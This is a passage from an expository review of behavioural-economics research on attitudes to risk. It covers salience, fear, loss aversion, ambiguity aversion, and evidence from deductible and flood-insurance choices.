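Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, in *Salience and Skewness Preferences*, had 62 students choose between a lottery and its mean payoff for sure, for several lotteries. The lotteries all had the same variance, but their skewness ranged from −1.5 (an 80% chance of 37.5 units, otherwise nothing) to +6.9 (a 2% chance of 135, otherwise 27.85). For each extra unit of skewness, the share of students who took the lottery rose by about 10 percentage points. Salience theory predicts this, but prospect theory can predict it too.

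Their other experiment, with 192 students, separates the two theories. In one pair, a left-skewed lottery paid 45 units with probability 0.64 and otherwise 20, while a right-skewed lottery paid 27 with probability 0.64 and otherwise 52. Each student saw the pair in two versions that differed only in which payoffs occurred together:

| Left-skewed pays | Right-skewed pays | Probability, opposite version | Probability, together version |
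|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 27 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 52 | 0.36 | – |
| 45 | 52 | – | 0.36 |
| 20 | 27 | – | 0.36 |

The largest gap favors the right-skewed lottery by 32 units in the opposite version and the left-skewed lottery by 18 units in the together version. Across three pairs of this type, about 60% chose the right-skewed lottery in the opposite version, about 13 percentage points more than in the together version. The shift was nearly the same size among the first 79 students and in a preregistered repeat with 113 others.

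In both versions, the worst payoff is 20, with probability 0.36. A person who gives that payoff a fixed decision weight, however large, should choose the same lottery both times. Expected utility and prospect theory also predict no change.

The students also chose between more strongly skewed lotteries, including A and B with every payoff reduced by 10. For these, the largest gap favors B's counterpart in both versions, so salience theory predicts no switch. More than 90% of choices went to the right-skewed lottery in each version.

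Regret is an alternative explanation, since people may dislike finding out that the other option would have paid much more. With only two options, salience theory is mathematically a special case of a general version of regret theory, so Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster can't rule out regret from the choices alone. But they consider it implausible, partly because students who took the sure amount in the first experiment never found out what the lottery would have paid.

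Nielsen, Sebald and Sørensen (2021) avoided this problem in *Testing for salience effects in choices under risk* by keeping the final outcomes fixed. Their 473 participants each made four decisions about how much of 100 Danish kroner to bet on a lottery with a 60% chance of success, with the rest going into a safe investment. The returns differed between decisions, but the researchers adjusted the starting money so that a bet of y kroner always left a participant with 100 + 0.7y after a success and 100 − 0.3y after a failure.

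| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return per krone after success | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Return per krone after failure | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Safe return per krone | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Success return ÷ safe return | 2.75 | 2.40 | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| Safe return ÷ failure return | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Average bet (kroner) | 67.5 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 76.5 |

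Failure stands out more than success in the first two decisions and less in the other two. Participants bet about 9 kroner more in the fourth decision than in the first, although the consequences were identical. Bets also rose between the first and second decisions, even though failure stood out in both, which fits the smooth version of the theory better than the ranked one. Expected utility, regret theory and disappointment aversion all predict no change. One version of prospect theory predicts higher bets, but would need implausible parameter values to match the data.

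Nielsen and colleagues estimate that raising the relative contrast in favor of success by 1% has the same effect as raising the odds of success by about 0.4%. By that estimate, the 40% chance of failure gets a weight of about 44% in the first decision and 38% in the fourth. Salience seems to have a real but small effect here. It could matter more for rare outcomes, which this experiment did not include.

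In *Menu-dependent risk attitudes*, a later paper, Chen, Golman and Somerville (2024) offered people a choice between a safer gamble, a moderately risky one and a long shot with poor odds. They varied the long shot's prize, expecting a bigger one to draw attention to large prizes in general and make the moderate gamble more attractive. Changing the prize had no effect on the choice between the safer and moderate gambles, though the experiment was large enough to detect an effect.

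This result is evidence against the idea, shared by salience theory and related theories, that a wider range of payoffs attracts more weight. It is weaker evidence against salience theory itself, because the theory's predictions are ambiguous when there are three or more options. The experiment varied only the upside, so it did not test whether a striking loss gets more weight.

Chen and colleagues also discuss an eye-tracking study of preference reversals, in which people choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Where people looked predicted how their valuations changed, as salience theory implies, but the effect was too small to change how often reversals happened by much.

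### Fear among finance professionals

Fear could make people more cautious even when nothing about a lottery draws attention to its downside. Cohn and colleagues tested this with 162 finance professionals at a trade fair. A computer randomly showed each participant an animated chart of a booming or crashing stock market and asked how they would invest in such a market. Participants then rated their fear from 0 to 6 and decided how much of 200 Swiss francs to put into a risky investment that paid back either two and a half times the stake or nothing. One participant in five received real money.

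When participants knew the chance of success was 50%, the boom group invested 58% of the money and the crash group 45%. When they didn't know the chance, the boom group invested 50% and the crash group 42%. The two groups made similar guesses about the unknown chance, so the charts probably changed their willingness to take risks rather than their beliefs.

The crash group's fear ratings were about half a point higher, and more fearful participants invested less. But measured fear explains only a small part of the difference in investment. Averaged over both tasks and adjusted for background, the crash group invested 9.8 percentage points less. Controlling for fear reduced this gap by only about an eighth, to 8.6 points. Cohn and colleagues suggest that fear is hard to measure precisely, so its role could be larger than it appears.

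They also ran an experiment that produced fear directly. Forty-one students made 84 investment decisions with electrodes on one hand, knowing that they might receive painful shocks during some decisions and only mild ones during others. The threat of pain lowered the average investment from 54.5% to 50.8% of the money in the first half and from 48.7% to 44.0% in the second. Actually receiving a shock made no difference. This is better evidence that fear reduces risk-taking, though waiting for a painful shock is also distracting, and students had only 5.5 seconds for each decision.

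Neither experiment isolates the extra weight given to the worst outcomes. The professionals faced a coin flip, and a frightened person might invest less in it either because they give the loss more weight or because they dislike any spread in outcomes.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Countercyclical risk aversion*, Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann (2018) repeated the boom-and-crash experiment with students. The charts did not affect how much the students invested or cause any systematic emotional reaction, and the students' emotions did not predict their investment.

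If the charts don't frighten students, this null result is weak evidence about the effects of fear. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019) therefore looked for stronger prompts in *On the priming of risk preferences*. They ran four experiments with 1,939 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The first used nearly the same charts and questions as the original. The second, which they ran twice, asked participants how a boom or crash would affect their own lives. In the third, participants described a time when they had won or lost money, and in the fourth they memorised adjectives from a story that presented risk as exciting or dangerous.

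The table shows the effects of the negative prompts relative to the positive ones, alongside the original result. All the experiments used the same fear scale and very similar investment tasks.

| Participants and prompt | Number | Change in fear (points) | Change in share invested (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals, market charts | 162 | +0.47 | −9.8 |
| Online workers, market charts | 294 | −0.09 | −4.9 |
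| Online workers, charts and own life | 391 | +0.77 | +2.5 |
| Online workers, charts and own life (repeat) | 402 | +0.49 | −0.2 |
| Online workers, own win or loss | 451 | +0.72 | −3.1 |
| Online workers, story about risk | 401 | −0.02 | −1.8 |

Three of the negative prompts frightened the online workers at least as much as the crash chart had frightened the professionals, but none significantly reduced investment. Fear ratings did not predict investment either. Alempaki and colleagues combined their results with those of the two earlier studies and estimated an effect of 0.08 standard deviations with known odds (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.20) and 0.03 with unknown odds (−0.05 to 0.12). The original effect with known odds was 0.42.

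Alempaki and colleagues offer three explanations. The original result may have been a false positive, it may have been a real effect that the small sample exaggerated, or the effect may be specific to people who think of themselves as professional investors. In the original experiment, participants who traded more often reacted slightly more strongly to the crash, which fits the last explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only repeating the experiment with finance professionals could show which explanation is correct.

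Low stakes may also explain the null results, because the online workers could earn at most $5 from their investments, while the professionals could earn up to 500 francs. Alempaki and colleagues think this is unlikely, since the students in the other replication had €25 each to invest and also showed no effect.

They suggest that general mood matters more than fear, because in the three experiments where the prompts changed people's emotions, participants who felt better also invested more. But mood can't fully explain the results, because in the first run of the second experiment, the crash prompt lowered mood by 1.6 points on a nine-point scale and people invested slightly more.

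### Bodily reactions to a rare loss

Corgnet, Cornand and Hanaki (2020), in *Tail events, emotions and risk taking*, studied emotion in a task with a rare, large loss. In each of 300 rounds, participants bid for an asset with a mean payoff of about 23 cents. It usually paid between 10 and 50 cents but had a 0.66% chance of losing €10. Participants risked €12 they had earned on an earlier day, so two such losses would usually bankrupt them. One participant drew the outcomes by hand from a bag of 302 tokens, two of which represented the large loss, so that nobody would suspect the experimenters of rigging the draws.

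Electrodes on the fingers recorded skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. Participants who were more aroused before bidding made lower bids and were less likely to go bankrupt. They also earned more in sessions where the large loss came up often. This is consistent with dread of the rare loss making people careful. But skin conductance measures the strength of an emotion and not its type, so the arousal might have been excitement. Some people may also have already judged the asset to be dangerous, and that judgment could have made them both more tense and more cautious.

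After a large loss came up, participants who did not hold the asset tended to lower their bids, as they would if they now thought the loss was more likely. Loss-averse participants who held it tended to raise their bids, especially if they had a strong emotional reaction. Everyone in a session saw the same draw, so new information about the odds doesn't easily explain why the two groups changed their bids in opposite directions.

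The bankruptcy rules may explain part of the increase. A participant who starts with €12 and loses €10 has €2 left, plus any gains so far, so another large loss may cost them much less than €10. This makes the asset a better bet than before. But the rules don't explain why the increase was greatest among the more loss-averse participants and those with the strongest emotional reactions.

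## Loss aversion and ambiguity aversion as causes

Attention can add weight to a windfall as easily as to a disaster, and attempts to repeat the main experiment on fear have mostly failed. Economists more often explain the dislike of bad outcomes by loss aversion, which gives losses more weight than gains of the same size, or by ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Loss aversion applies only when a reference point separates gains from losses, and ambiguity aversion applies only when people don't know or don't believe the probabilities.

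### The value function

Prospect theory measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually a person's current position. Tversky and Kahneman gave each outcome x the value

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The exponents α and β set how quickly the value of extra dollars declines, and λ is the weight of losses relative to gains. The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ, so a loss of $10 is 2.25 times as bad as a gain of $10 is good.

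Loss aversion explains caution over small stakes much better than a curved utility function does. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that anyone with concave utility of wealth who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Someone whose utility has no curvature but who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) also refuses the small bet, but accepts the large one once the gain exceeds $2,000.

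### How strong and how common loss aversion is

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete summary of the evidence, covering 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. It puts the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The median estimate is lower, at 1.69 in an earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), because a few very high estimates pull up the mean.

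Narrower reviews have found less loss aversion. Walasek and co-authors fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles on lotteries that mix gains with losses and got an average loss-aversion coefficient of 1.31. Neumann and Böckenholt found 1.49 in studies of how consumers choose brands, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between the studies.

*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) poses a more serious challenge. It reports surveys with real payments among 3,000 people representative of the US population. One question offered an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $12, a bet that loses a dollar on average. Sixty percent of the general population took it, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists asked to predict the result expected 30% of the general population to accept.

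These people were not simply fond of gambling, since only 39% of the general sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, compared with 49% of the students. Chapman and colleagues estimated λ for each person from a series of choices that adapted to earlier answers. Depending on the sample, 47% to 57% of the general population were "loss tolerant" (λ below 1), compared with 16% to 32% of students. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability.

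Chapman and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more loss aversion partly because of their reliance on students and partly because of the bets they offered. One well-known survey gave people 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average, so it had little chance of detecting people who would accept a bet that did. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, reviews other critiques and concludes that the effect is conditional, typically appearing when the stakes are significant and refusing the bet doesn't simply leave things as they are.

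Most of the experiments on skewness and decision weights used students, who tend to be loss averse, so loss aversion could still explain those results despite the American surveys. But the surveys make it a poor explanation for anything that most of the population is supposed to share.

### Shifting A and B

Even for strongly loss-averse people, this explanation applies only when the worst outcome is a loss, because λ depends on whether an outcome is a loss, not on where it ranks. In lottery A, the $10 is the worst outcome but still a gain, so loss aversion gives it no extra weight.

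Subtracting the same sum from every payoff of A and B shows when loss aversion does matter. The values in this table assume λ = 2, true probabilities and no curvature.

| Subtracted | A pays (10%, 90%) | B pays (90%, 10%) | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10, $50 | $42, $82 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| $40 | −$30, $10 | $2, $42 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| $60 | −$50, −$10 | −$18, $22 | −28.0 | −30.2 |
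| $90 | −$80, −$40 | −$48, −$8 | −88.0 | −88.0 |

Subtracting $40 from every payoff turns A's worst payoff into a loss and leaves B with only gains, so a loss-averse person now prefers B. Subtracting $60 instead makes the same person prefer A, even though A's worst payoff is much lower than B's. This happens because B's rare $22 is the only gain left in either lottery, and gains count half as much as losses. Subtracting $90 turns every payoff into a loss, so λ multiplies both lotteries' values equally and they tie again.

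All four rows follow from one formula. With a constant ratio and no curvature, the value of a lottery is its mean minus (λ − 1) times its expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss's size times its probability. Loss aversion of this kind therefore can't explain why people discount the worse of two gains, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did when they valued a lottery with a 90% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $50 at only $83. It also can't explain why Bleichrodt and van Bruggen's participants were mostly prudent when every outcome was a gain and mostly imprudent when every outcome was a loss.

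The formula also gives a dollar of moderate loss the same weight as a dollar of extreme loss. Suppose the 10% chance of losing $30 in the second row becomes a 5% chance of losing $10 and a 5% chance of losing $50. The expected loss is still $3, so A is still worth 3.0. A person who dislikes the change has some reason other than loss aversion.

With Tversky and Kahneman's curved value function and true probabilities, the change even makes A slightly better, because the curve flattens as losses grow. Their decision weights more than offset this and make A worse overall, but that effect doesn't come from loss aversion. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers and found an average curvature of 0.29 for losses. This corresponds to an exponent of 0.71, which makes losing $1,000 only about five times as bad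 as losing $100. Under this value function, people are sensitive to crossing from gain to loss, but progressively less sensitive to each further dollar lost.

When gambles mix losses and gains, we can compare the effect of loss aversion with that of the decision weights. With all of Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, A after the $40 shift is as bad as a sure loss of $1.0, and B is as good as a sure gain of $8.4. Removing loss aversion by setting λ to 1 makes A as good as a sure gain of $2.2 and leaves B unchanged. The gap shrinks from $9.4 to $6.2, so about two thirds of it remains.

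### Measuring losses from expectations

A defender of loss aversion can reply that the objection uses the wrong reference point. Someone who plays lottery A probably expects $50, and may experience the $10 as a loss of $40. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin built this idea into a theory in which people judge an outcome against what they expected to get.

Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, found some support for the idea that people measure losses from what they expect. In one of their two experiments, 500 people decided how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row, and otherwise received a payment that did not depend on their work. In one condition this fixed payment was probably nothing (a 45% chance, with a 5% chance of $20), and in the other it was probably $20. Each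 row has the same return in both conditions, so people who measure losses from the status quo should do the same amount of work in each. Loss-averse people who measure losses from their expectations should work more when they expect $20, to avoid ending up far below it.

Earlier experiments on this theory gave contradictory results. Campos-Mercade and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that everyone is loss averse, because the theory predicts opposite reactions from people who weigh gains more heavily than losses. They first measured each person's attitude and classed about three quarters as loss averse and one quarter as gain-seeking. More loss-averse people reacted more strongly to the change in expectations. Gain-seekers reacted in the opposite direction in one experiment, as predicted, but in the other they reacted in the same direction as loss-averse people, though less strongly.

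If people judge outcomes by their expectations, loss aversion can affect choices among gains. It still doesn't produce a preference for B. In the version of the theory for choices made well before the outcome is known, a person compares each payoff with every other payoff the lottery could have produced. With no curvature, this gives

value = mean − (λ − 1) × Σ pᵢpⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the sum covers each pair of different payoffs once. Lottery A has one pair, so the sum is 0.1 × 0.9 × 40 = 3.6. B's two payoffs are also $40 apart and have the same probabilities in reverse, so its sum is also 3.6. The lotteries tie for every value of λ.

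Georgalos, Paya and Peel (2024), in *The Kőszegi-Rabin Expectations-based Model and Risk-apportionment Tasks*, worked out what the theory implies for the tasks that measure prudence and temperance. Applied to the lotteries used earlier, with λ = 2, it gives these values:

| Choice | First lottery | Second lottery | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| G or H (symmetric gamble) | $23.75 | $23.75 | Indifference |
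| E or F (left-skewed gamble) | $2.08 | $1.92 | E, the imprudent choice |
| J or K (two gambles) | $35.00 | $35.63 | K, the intemperate choice |

At λ = 2 the formula equals the average of the worse of two draws, so the pessimist with the weighting function q² makes the same choices. In the last two rows, the person takes the lottery with the *lower* worst payoff. The theory predicts prudence only for some right-skewed gambles, such as one that usually loses a little and occasionally wins a lot.

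Few people behave this way. Georgalos and colleagues analyzed Bleichrodt and van Bruggen's data on even-odds gains and, allowing for mistakes, estimated that 6% of participants were both neutral about prudence and intemperate, as the theory requires. With smaller probabilities, 13% were risk averse but neutral about prudence, while 61% were risk averse and prudent. The gamble's skew did not significantly affect how often people chose prudently in Ebert and Wiesen's data or in a later experiment with the same design, although under the theory it should.

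Even these small shares may overstate support for the theory, because people who choose at random also look neutral. However, the test assumes that utility is linear in money. If utility is concave, the theory can predict prudence for symmetric gambles, but the curvature produces that prudence and loss aversion adds nothing.

### Ellsberg's problem

Ambiguity aversion concerns probabilities instead of payoffs. Daniel Ellsberg set out the standard example in 1961. One box holds 50 purple and 50 orange balls, and another holds 100 purple and orange balls in unknown proportions. A person chooses a box and wins a prize for drawing a purple ball from it.

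Many people choose the box with the known mixture whether purple or orange wins. No single estimate of the unknown mixture can justify both choices. Someone who avoids the unknown box when purple wins must think that fewer than half its balls are purple, and should then prefer that box when orange wins.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maxmin rule as an explanation. Under this rule, a person considers a set of probability distributions, works out an option's expected utility under each, and values the option at the lowest result. If the unknown box might contain anywhere from 30 to 70 purple balls, a bet on purple is valued like a 30% chance of winning, and so is a bet on orange, which makes both look worse than the known 50% chance.

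The maxmin rule leaves no room for hope. The alpha-maxmin rule adds some by valuing an option at

α × lowest expected utility + (1 − α) × highest expected utility.

An α of 1 gives back the maxmin rule, and an α of 0 means that the person counts on the most favorable distribution.

The set of distributions still has to come from somewhere. Alain Chateauneuf and co-authors suggested a simple version in 2007, in which a person starts from a best guess but trusts it only partly. They call the resulting weights neo-additive. If δ is the degree of distrust, the value of an option is

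(1 − δ) × expected utility under the best guess + δ × [α × utility of the worst outcome + (1 − α) × utility of the best outcome].

Suppose the balls come in ten colors, one of which wins, and a person's best guess is a 10% chance of winning. With δ = 0.40, the guess gets 60% of the weight and contributes 6 percentage points. The remaining 40% could add anywhere from 0 to 40 points, so the person considers chances from 6% to 46%. With a weight of α = 0.56 on the lowest chance, the bet is as good as a known chance of 0.56 × 6% + 0.44 × 46%, or about 24%. This person would rather bet on the unknown box than on a known 10% chance.

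### How much weight the worst distribution gets

The values 0.56 and 0.40 are estimates for the United States from *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2015). The researchers offered 3,258 members of a representative survey panel a chance to win $15 by choosing between a box with known odds and a box with unknown odds. They adjusted the known odds after each choice until they had roughly found the odds at which the person considered the two boxes equally good. They did this with one winning color out of two, one out of ten and nine out of ten. The next table applies their estimates to each case.

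| Best guess of winning | Range considered | Equivalent known chance, α = 0.56 | Equivalent known chance, maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% to 46% | 24% | 6% |
| 50% | 30% to 70% | 48% | 30% |
| 90% | 54% to 94% | 72% | 54% |

An α of 0.56 means that the worst distribution gets only slightly more weight than the best one. For the box with two colors, 52% of people were ambiguity averse, 38% preferred the unknown box and 10% were indifferent. When nine of ten colors won, 58% were averse, but when only one won, 60% preferred the unknown box. The data clearly rejected the maxmin rule, which predicts that people would be averse in all three cases.

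In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues measured these attitudes through investments. Participants divided money between three securities, each of which paid out in one state of the world. They knew the probability of one state but not of the other two. Someone who worries about the worst possible probabilities can buy equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities, so that the unknown split of probability between their states doesn't matter. Participants differed a great deal, but many bought nearly equal amounts.

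Ambiguity aversion seems to be a fairly stable trait. In the survey *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments*, investors who were averse to ambiguity about one asset tended to be averse to it about others, including a familiar company's stock, a foreign stock index and a cryptocurrency. Hey and Pace (2014) compared several theories of ambiguity aversion in *The explanatory and predictive power of non two-stage-probability theories* and found that the most sophisticated ones were not much better at predicting choices.

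If people knew the payoffs of A and B but only had best guesses of 10% and 90% for the odds, the American estimates would imply a strong preference for B. With linear utility, A would be worth $38.6 and B $51.4. Ambiguity can therefore create almost the same extra weight on the best and worst outcomes as prospect theory's inverse-S curve. The $12.8 gap comes entirely from people's limited trust in their best guess, because each lottery's payoffs are $40 apart and more pessimism about the odds (a higher α) lowers both values by the same amount.

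### Losses and unlikely events

The classic experiments on ambiguity aversion involve gains with moderate probabilities, whereas a disaster is an unlikely loss. Dimmock and colleagues also asked about hypothetical losses, and found that people tended to prefer ambiguity rather than avoid it.

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, varied both conditions within one experiment. More than 500 participants each faced one type of bet, such as a 50% or 10% chance of gaining or losing €20, and chose between known odds and unknown odds. All of them started with €20, so the losses were real. From earlier studies, the researchers expected this pattern:

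| | Chance of about 50% | Chance of about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of €20 | Avoid unknown odds | Prefer unknown odds |
| Loss of €20 | Prefer unknown odds | Avoid unknown odds |

The researchers confirmed ambiguity aversion for gains at even odds. In the other cases, people were mostly neutral or preferred the unknown odds. The full pattern, including ambiguity aversion for unlikely losses, appeared only after the researchers excluded the many participants who were close to neutral.

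Neo-additive weights explain why unlikely losses might be different. If the best guess for a loss is 10%, a person with δ = 0.40 considers chances from 6% to 46%, and nearly all of that range is worse than 10%. Even someone who leans towards the favorable end, giving the worst distribution a weight of 0.4, treats the loss as if it had a 22% chance of happening. At a best guess of 50%, the same person treats it as a 46% chance and prefers the unknown odds to a known 50% chance. The rare loss gets extra weight because its probability is vague, and a rare windfall gets extra weight for the same reason.

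People also seem to care how ambiguity combines with other misfortunes. Baillon, Schlesinger and van de Kuilen (2017), in *Measuring higher order ambiguity preferences*, adapted the prudence and temperance tasks so that the unavoidable risks affected the chance of winning a prize instead of its amount. Most choices were consistent with ambiguity aversion, ambiguity prudence and ambiguity temperance.

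### The worst outcome and the worst distribution

The maxmin rule doesn't necessarily give the worst outcome extra weight, because the worst distribution need not make that outcome more likely. Suppose a box holds 10 red balls and 90 others that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Drawing red pays nothing, blue pays $40 and green pays $60. The worst distribution has 90 blue balls and no green ones. A maxmin person with linear utility who considers every possible mixture therefore values a draw at 0.9 × $40 = $36, and gives the outcome of getting nothing a weight of 10%, equal to its probability.

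Now suppose someone opens the box and counts 45 balls of each of the other colors. The maxmin person's value for the box rises to its mean of $45, and they are no longer cautious. A person who gives half the weight to the mean and half to the worst outcome values the box at only $22.50 after the count, because they still give extra weight to drawing the red ball, however much they learn about the odds.

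Neo-additive weights make fear of the worst outcome hard to separate from fear of unknown probabilities, because the person always considers distributions that put more probability on the worst outcome. The two fears can still favor different choices in practice, as when most of Kagan and colleagues' participants chose a wait with unknown probabilities over one with a known thick tail.

### Do people believe the stated probabilities?

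Most of the evidence on decision weights comes from experiments that state every probability. Laeven and Stadje (2026), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, point out that the standard theories of ambiguity, including the maxmin rule, reduce to expected utility when probabilities are known. These theories therefore can't explain the Allais problem. Laeven and Stadje combine the maxmin rule with rank-dependent weights because ambiguity aversion alone isn't enough to explain it.

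Ambiguity aversion could still matter if participants distrust the experimenter. Researchers usually check for this by letting people pick their own winning color, since an experimenter who doesn't know the color can't rig an unknown box against it. Dimmock and colleagues offered this option to 250 people and did not offer it to another 250. Fewer than 1% of those who could change the color did so, and the two groups had similar attitudes to ambiguity.

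That test addresses distrust of the unknown box but not of the stated odds, while Kocher and colleagues addressed both. Their participants chose a color before hearing the rules and could inspect the unknown bag afterwards. For the known odds, the chips lay in view on a table, and a randomly chosen participant put them into the bag and made the draw. Participants' prices for bets with known odds still showed the usual extra weight on small probabilities. These prices were also uncorrelated with attitudes to unknown odds, which would be surprising if both reflected the same distrust.

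Suspicion cannot explain why people typically pay more than the expected value for a 10% chance of a prize, because a person who expects to be cheated should pay less.

People may trust the experimenter completely and still have only a vague sense of what "10%" means, and this kind of doubt is harder to dismiss. In *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, Henkel made events more ambiguous and found that people who had more trouble assigning a probability also reacted less to differences in likelihood. If stated odds seem vague as well, people should give extra weight to rare outcomes, both the best and the worst.

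One way to test this is to reduce the vagueness without changing the odds. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Oprea and Vieider in which participants read a full description of each lottery and also saw samples from it. The samples added no information about the odds, but the usual insensitivity to likelihood disappeared. This fits the idea that people had not fully absorbed the stated numbers, though samples may also change choices by drawing attention to typical outcomes. The result doesn't support a special fear of the worst distribution, because insensitivity to likelihood inflates the weight of rare gains as well as rare losses.

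## Insurance purchases and market prices

Participants in experiments usually know the odds and seldom risk more than a few hundred dollars. People who insure a house or own shares risk far more, but nobody tells them the odds. Researchers who study these decisions must estimate the odds from past claims or returns and assume that the people making the decisions had similar figures in mind.

### A choice between deductibles

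A deductible is the part of an insurance claim that the customer pays. In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (2010), Sydnor found that most home-insurance customers chose a low deductible, although the extra premium was much more than they could expect to save on claims. A standard utility curve can explain this choice only with implausibly high risk aversion.

Suppose a household has a 5% chance of making a claim this year. It can pay $200 for a policy with a $1,000 deductible, or more for one with a $500 deductible. The lower deductible saves an average of $25 (5% of $500), but the household would pay up to $50 extra for it. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) uses this example to show that two quite different households would pay the same $50.

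One insurance buyer has linear utility but acts as if the chance of a claim were 10%, when it is actually 5%. The other uses the correct chance but has a sharply curved utility function, with a coefficient of absolute risk aversion of 0.00222. If the second buyer's risk aversion stayed at that level for all stakes, that buyer would refuse an even chance of losing $313 or winning any sum, however large.

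A third deductible distinguishes the two households. The household that overweights the claim would pay another $25 to lower its deductible from $500 to $250, because it values every dollar of cover at 10 cents. The household with curved utility would pay only $18.61, because each dollar of loss matters less to it when the remaining loss is smaller.

### How much extra weight a claim gets

Barseghyan and colleagues applied this idea to 4,170 US households that had each chosen deductibles for car collisions, other car damage and the home. They estimated every household's claim probabilities from over a million yearly records for each type of policy. The table shows what a household would pay, calculated from their estimates, to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500 if the policy with the higher deductible costs $200.

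| Claim probability | Average saving | Probability households acted on | Would pay, full model | Would pay, curved utility only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | 8.3% | $57 | $34 |
| 5% | $25 | 11.1% | $75 | $75 |
| 10% | $50 | 15.6% | $104 | $131 |

The full model combines overweighted claims with slightly curved utility. The model in the last column has no overweighting, so it needs far more curvature to explain the same purchases. It implies that a household would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $54 or winning any sum, however large. In the full model, the corresponding loss is about $1,080. The model without overweighting also overstates how strongly households react to differences in claim probability.

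Households acted as if a claim were about six percentage points more likely than it was, whether its true probability was 2% or 10%. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses gives similar weights (6%, 11% and 17% for probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10%), but Barseghyan and colleagues think it fits poorly overall because its weights approach zero as the probability does.

Loss aversion explains insurance purchases less well. If losses are measured from the household's starting wealth, every outcome is a loss, since even a year without a claim costs the premium, so loss aversion doesn't affect the choice. If they are measured from expectations, loss aversion strong enough to make a 2% chance count as 8.3% would make a 10% chance count as 39%, which is too high to fit the choices households make. Disappointment aversion fails for the same reason.

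This is some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory that people give a bad outcome more weight than its probability. But a claim is both the worst outcome and an unlikely one, so the evidence doesn't show whether people overweight it because it is the worst or because it is unlikely. Barseghyan and colleagues also cite an exception, a 1994 study of insurance for household telephone wiring that found little sign of distorted probabilities.

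### The same flood, at two sizes of loss

A $1,000 deductible is a small loss compared with a disaster. Flood insurance allows a test with larger losses because US customers choose both a deductible and a coverage limit, the most the policy will pay. In *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*, Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) studied over 100,000 households that had bought this insurance from the federal programme and lived in flood-prone areas.

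Over 94% of households chose one of the two lowest deductibles out of six, and 77% bought enough cover to rebuild the whole house. The full cover is surprising because nearly all of these households paid more than their policy's expected payout, and an expected-utility maximiser who does so should leave part of the house uninsured. To insure it fully, the median household would need a relative risk aversion of at least 112. A person that cautious would refuse a coin flip between losing 1% of their wealth and winning any sum, however large.

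Rank-dependent utility explains both choices much better than expected utility does. On average, it overpredicts the share of the house that people insure by 2 percentage points, while expected utility underpredicts it by 34. But the model implies that households gave more extra weight to the smaller loss, which a dread of catastrophe would not explain. The median annual chance of a flood was 1.33%. Households acted as if it were 10% when choosing the deductible, where a few thousand dollars were at stake, and 3.3% when choosing the limit, where they could lose most of a house.

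Some of this may not reflect customers' preferences. Collier and Ragin (2018), in *The Influence of Sellers on Contract Choice*, found that about 12% of new flood policyholders bought cover for more than it would cost to rebuild their home. No ordinary theory of risk explains that. The share ranged from zero to a third across insurers, though all sold the same product at the same price. If sellers can talk people into useless cover, they can presumably influence their choice of deductible too.

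### People who don't insure against disasters

Everyone in these studies had bought insurance. Lenders require flood cover for many mortgaged homes in high-risk zones, but outside those zones it is optional, and fewer than 5% of homeowners have tended to buy it. Cover for other disasters is often too low. *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance* (Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder, 2024) found that most homeowners with policies from 24 insurers in Colorado did not have enough insurance to rebuild after a total loss. Among households that lost their homes in a major wildfire, those with larger shortfalls were less likely to apply for a rebuilding permit within a year.

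Many people pay too much to avoid losing $500 but leave themselves exposed to losing a house. In 1977, Paul Slovic and co-authors reported a similar pattern in laboratory experiments. Participants were more willing to insure against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones with the same average cost. If people gave the worst outcome extra weight because of its severity, we would expect the reverse.

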